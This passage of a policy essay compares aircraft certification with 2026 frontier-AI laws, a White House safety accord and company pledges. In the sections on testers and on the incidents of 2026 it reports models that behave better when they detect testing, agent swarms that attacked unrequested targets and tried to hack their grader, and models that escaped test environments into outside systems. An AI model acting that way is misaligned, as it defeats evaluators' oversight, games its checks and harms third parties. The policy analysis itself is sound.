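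Some of what went wrong came from a decision the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign, the most important fact for their decision, until after the Lion Air crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted, to settle a criminal charge, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial.

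The FAA also failed to act on what it did know. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, including over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents said the FAA delegated too much to industry.

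Democratic staff wrote the House report, and they blamed regulatory capture as well as Boeing. In January 2020, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary had found the certification system basically sound and recommended improvements to delegation. Congress took a middle course that December, keeping delegation but requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and managers who improperly pressure them can be fined. The agency may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

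The FAA had already taken back Boeing's power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. The FAA's final check before certifying the plane had not revealed the missing bolts.

Boeing has since regained this authority. Starting on 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported comparable quality over eight months whichever of them issued the certificates, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for every 737 MAX and 787. It had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025. The comparison was a sensible test, although Boeing knew that the FAA was watching its results. It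 also covered only whether workers had built each aircraft to the approved design, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design itself.

### What the AI laws require

Three American states and the European Union use several of these methods for frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

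The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it shows companies how to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
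| Safety framework | Company publishes it | Company publishes it | Company publishes it | Company gives it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the most serious risks | None in the act | For staff who handle the most serious risks | Under a general EU law |
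| Outside check | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Company describes how it uses outside assessors | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's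 control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

Each company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California and New York require identical frameworks, though New York's bill (New York State Senate, 2026) asks for a description "in detail" and California's does not. In all three states a company must obey its own framework, but no official has to accept the framework first, whereas the British regulator must accept an offshore safety case. The laws also set no limit on how much risk a company may take, so they lack the legal minimum that did so well in the worked model.

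A company can face a fine for breaking a precise promise, so its lawyers may prefer vague ones. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since outsiders can compare what a company does with what it published.

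In all three states, a company has only 24 hours to report an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the definition of an incident is narrow. A company must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. It must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most other near misses, the kind that pilots report to NASA, are exempt. The EU code is broader here, because it asks companies to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

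Companies must also send all three states a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. Summaries are normally due every three months. A company in California can set another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to any change. Kwon and Casper, who wrote before Illinois passed its act, point out that California and New York don't receive the test results behind the summaries and have no independent way to verify the summaries. Both laws also call for a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

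California's whistleblower rules give strong protection, but only to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a serious danger. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month. A similar rule for aircraft might have covered Boeing's FAA representatives but not a factory supervisor like Pierson, who would have had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

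### Outside auditors and government testers

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement will be binding, unlike the audit clause in the White House accord of September 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and may see any materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

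But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there made auditors more truthful. An auditor whose fee is fixed can still lose next year's contract. The state also receives only a redacted report. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and the act gives officials no clear right to see those passages.

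The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company with poor safeguards could pass if it had described them honestly, as it could under the audits Google has proposed.

Government testing bodies can help expose poor safeguards because they examine the models directly. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States soon followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. In 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's testers combined two weaknesses into an attack that could take control of the agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed both weaknesses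 within one business day.

Governments also know things that companies don't. Anthropic's staff cannot easily judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant information is secret. The American nuclear weapons agency has helped the company build a filter that separates harmless questions from worrying ones.

Under a voluntary agreement, though, the developer decides which version of a model the testers see and how long they have. It can release the model even if they object. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it in public. The EU has gone further by giving its AI Office legal powers. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test a model through the developer's systems or its source code, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

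Even a tester with full access can get the wrong answer. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make their cars do this, but an AI model can learn to do it without anyone at the company intending it to. The developer may not know this has happened, in which case a law requiring it to disclose everything it knows would not reveal the problem.

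## Who should set the safeguards on the most advanced AI?

Three years after Schmidt said that AI companies should define the technology's boundaries, the US government agreed with him, but several leading companies did not. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI developers to slow down, with governments' help. That weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause, as Olson reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026). On 29 September President Trump told the industry's leaders to police themselves.

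Trump had favoured this approach since taking office. In January 2025 he rescinded President Biden's order for agencies to develop AI standards, and that December he signed one seeking to override state AI laws, according to Koonin (2026). The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that because American companies lead the world in AI, the government should work with them and "not stifle them". In October the reporter Garance Burke wrote in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

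### The White House accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Trump. (He ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) They were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text, most of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

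| Layer | Who does the work | What the accord asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's staff | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially where they might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and keep them from hacking into other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
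| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls operate as intended |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

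The words "as intended" matter because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop half of all requests for help with a biological weapon. If the filter stops half, an auditor could approve it as operating as intended, although the other half get through. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same weakness. The four layers include no limit on how much risk a company may take, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no penalty for a company that ignores them.

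Setting safeguards involves five tasks, but the accord gives outsiders a part only in checking, and each company picks its own outsider. The internal team could still be useful if it works like the group that tested the space shuttle's software, which treated the programmers as adversaries. The board committee could help too, because it lets worried staff bypass the chief executive. But directors answer to the company and its shareholders, so they share the conflict of interest that the committee is supposed to correct.

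Amodei and the White House adviser David Sacks disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

### What the companies and their employees wanted

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their view matters because people who work on a machine can judge its dangers very differently from their managers, as NASA's engineers did. Many AI employees also own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost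 them money.

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become good enough at building its own successors that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

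He did not support a pause in 2023, because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers so much that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second step needs the government's help, partly because antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and some agreements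 could be illegal even if they serve a good cause.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. This is a good model for access but not for independence, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but Olson reports that critics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety groups employ former employees of the leading AI companies and accept free use of those companies' models.

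Finding evaluators without such ties will be hard. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies mostly control. People who know how to test a frontier model usually learned to do so at a frontier company or with help from one. A government could at least address the financial ties by paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to companies at random, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors.

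In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would delay great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

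Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only when they can show that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. This would be convenient for regulators, who would need only one number for each model. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. So even insiders who agree that there should be a limit have trouble saying how to measure it.

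Other companies asked for less. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) presented Google's proposed standards body in June as a middle way between too much regulation and none. The body would verify audits, but the audits would be voluntary. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of others formed a voluntary safety alliance after the OpenAI incident. SpaceX therefore supported both a possible pause and a voluntary scheme within weeks, which makes the industry's position hard to summarize.

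### Distrust from two directions

Opponents of regulation and people who want much more of it both doubt the companies' motives. Sacks has repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thinks that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

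Vice President J. D. Vance made a similar point in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. At the White House in September 2026, he praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). These positions are hard to reconcile, because the financial interest that makes a company's request for regulation suspect should also make its promise to regulate itself suspect.

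Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, applies the suspicion to both. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote that "Power does not regulate itself." He thinks the important choice is whether the companies or "democratic institutions answerable to the public" will write the rules. Without legislation, he argues, a company is accountable only when it chooses to be. After the September proposals, he made the case again in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), which calls for AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that lists Google, Amazon and Meta among its donors, so he was arguing against the interests of some of its funders.

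His argument is about who has the right to decide, and leaves open whether legislators could do the job well. Another Brookings article, *Governing the AI transition*, describes making laws during such a change as both important and risky. Amodei also worries about speed, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

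Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want Congress to find a course between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They would give civil society and the people AI affects a part in making the rules. These groups would bring knowledge that companies and officials lack, as the emergency doctors did with knives.

Anthropic's critics also include people who want more caution. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and by 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Some signatories wanted AI to develop faster and others wanted it to slow down,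 so their agreement about Anthropic is weak evidence of which rules they would support.

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company at the front of the field can lead others to adopt its safeguards. Amodei gives hiring as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that employees can see and that require little sacrifice, but losing candidates is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

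### What became of earlier promises

AI companies have been making safety promises since 2023, so researchers can check whether the companies kept them. In July of that year, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies later joined them. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what new models could do.

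In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure openness as much as safety, because a company might have good security that it does not describe in public. Even so, the public cannot rely on a company's commitments if the company does not disclose enough for anyone outside to check them.

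Companies can also interpret their promises loosely. In March 2025 Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without the safety report that critics thought it had promised. Google called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later.

A second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to say how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries to assess the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since the summit. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have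 scored only 52%.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or say which capabilities would make them pause. Unless a company states these limits, outsiders cannot show that it has crossed them. Low marks from outsiders could just mean that the criteria were too demanding for a young industry, but setting such limits was close to the central promises made in Seoul.

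In 2023 Anthropic made an unusually specific promise to stop training more powerful models if it did not yet have the safeguards that its own policy required. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

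Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little except to put a less careful company in front. But the same reasoning applies to every company at the frontier, and if they all follow it, each one's safeguards will depend on what the least careful company is doing. A voluntary pledge also can do little against a serious hazard, because a company can easily keep a promise to pause while its models are too weak to trigger it, and has most reason to drop the promise when a pause would start to cost money.

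### The incidents of 2026

The companies' own safeguards failed several times in 2026. The best-known failure involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

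Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, treats the incident as a problem for other AI companies too. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment. KQED reports that AI agents have meddled with US government websites and healthcare data. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, so a company will sometimes stop on its own when a danger becomes public and embarrassing.

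These incidents weaken the case for relying on insiders' knowledge, since the developers did not expect their models to behave this way. But outsiders did not predict it either, and they learned about several of the cases only because the companies disclosed them. State laws require companies to report few near misses of this kind. The most useful evidence about frontier AI in 2026 therefore came partly from voluntary disclosure, and a company that expected a fine or a lost contract might disclose less.

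On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

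The report resembles what happened at OceanGate and NASA, but a warning that came true is weaker evidence than it looks, because large companies get many warnings and reporters look for the ones that turned out to be right. To judge OpenAI's executives fairly, we would need to know how many warnings they received, how specific these were, and how many they acted on. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could find this out, but an auditor who only checked whether the existing controls were working as intended might not look into it.

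Money makes such warnings harder to heed. According to Basu's summary of a Reuters report, Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that rich could pay for damage that would bankrupt a small developer, so Shavell's problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they do is less severe here, at least for disasters of moderate size. But the company's shares would probably collapse after a major disaster, just when victims needed compensation, and no company could pay for an existential one.

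### Why would a company ask for a law?

In the worked model, a builder's report that its product is very dangerous is fairly credible, because it can lead to a stricter safeguard than the builder wants. Whether Amodei's or Altman's warnings deserve the same trust depends on whether regulation would hurt or help their companies.

One explanation is that each company wants its rivals bound too. Lawfare puts this collective action problem at the heart of AI risk. Suppose there are five companies. One that slows down alone loses $10 billion in sales to the others, but if all five slow down, each loses only $2 billion, because customers have nowhere faster to go. Suppose also that each company's slowdown makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $1 billion to every one of the five:

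| What happens | Lost sales | Value of greater safety | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows down alone | $10 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $9 billion |
| All five slow down | $2 billion | $5 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| The other four slow down and it does not | None | $4 billion | Gain of at least $4 billion |

A company in this position would race while sincerely asking for a law to stop it from racing. It would also be tempted to break a voluntary agreement, since it does best when only the others slow down. The accord has no penalties, so it cannot stop companies from racing as a law could.

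The other explanation is that established companies want barriers to entry, as Stigler would have expected. A licence that costs $50 million is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. Strict rules could also hurt the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Olson reports that many American businesses use such models because they are cheaper and easier to customise, and that most of the best ones are Chinese. Restricting them would remove a competitor of the leading American companies, but it might also hurt defenders. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* mentions that Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model to protect itself from OpenAI's agents.

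Both explanations predict that a large company will call for regulation, so the call itself cannot separate them. The details of the rules it supports are more informative:

| Evidence | If the company wants rivals bound | If it wants to keep newcomers out |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | It accepts an exemption for those whose models are not dangerous | It opposes the exemption |
| Cost of the rule | It accepts costs that rise with a model's danger | It prefers a fixed cost that small firms can't afford |
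| Its own lead | It accepts limits that let rivals catch up | It supports only limits that preserve the lead |
| Open-weight models | It wants limits on those that fail a safety test | It wants limits on all of them |

Anthropic's record fits the first explanation somewhat better. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers. A company that wanted to keep start-ups out would have had little reason to support that law. But SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, so it added little work for Anthropic and some for its larger rivals.

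Amodei's proposed waiting period is a harder case. Suppose Anthropic reaches a given capability level in January and a rival reaches it in May. If each must then wait 90 days before using its model to build the next one, Anthropic resumes in April and the rival in August. Anthropic keeps its four-month lead, much as Sacks and Gurley feared. Altman and Brockman's limit might work differently. If nobody could go beyond that level until December, because adequate safeguards took that long to develop, the rival would have caught up in May. A leader that preferred this second kind of limit would be giving up a valuable lead, which would make its warnings easier to believe.

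OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2024 his company opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, saying that the federal government should make such rules. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025, according to The Straits Times. He has also backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws. People give money to politicians for many reasons, but this pattern does not suggest that OpenAI is eager for any law that would bind its rivals.

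It better fits a third explanation, that companies expect some regulation and want to shape it. They would rather follow one national rule than 50 state ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American-led standards body. A Brookings article called the proposal "obviously self-serving" and linked it to the industry's wish for uniform rules. The article also argued that such standards could serve the public if governments made them cover more than the companies wanted.

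Better evidence may come once the leading AI companies sell shares to the public, because economists can then see how share prices move on the day a bill passes or fails. If investors expect a law to keep out competitors, the leading companies' shares should rise and those of smaller developers should fall, but if they expect it to restrain the leaders, the leaders' shares should fall. The worldwide dip in markets after the September call for a pause mostly showed how much of the economy depends on AI. Lobbying records would help too, particularly if they showed which clauses a company tried to remove from a bill it publicly supported.

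Legislators can act without first settling why a company asked for regulation. They can exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and avoid large fixed fees. Such a law would still bind the company's rivals but would do little to keep new competitors out, so the company's reaction to the draft would be good evidence of which it had wanted.

### What the public wants

Americans do not seem to trust AI companies to set the safeguards alone. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Lawfare cites a survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if that slowed progress.

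These answers are relevant to how much risk is acceptable, which is for the public to decide. They are much less useful for choosing between a waiting period and a limit on capability, since few respondents will have thought about either. People may also like a slowdown less when they learn what they would lose personally, such as a medicine arriving two years late, than when they are only told of "slower progress".

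Many Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Many Americans apparently want the government to make rules for AI even though they doubt that it will make good ones.
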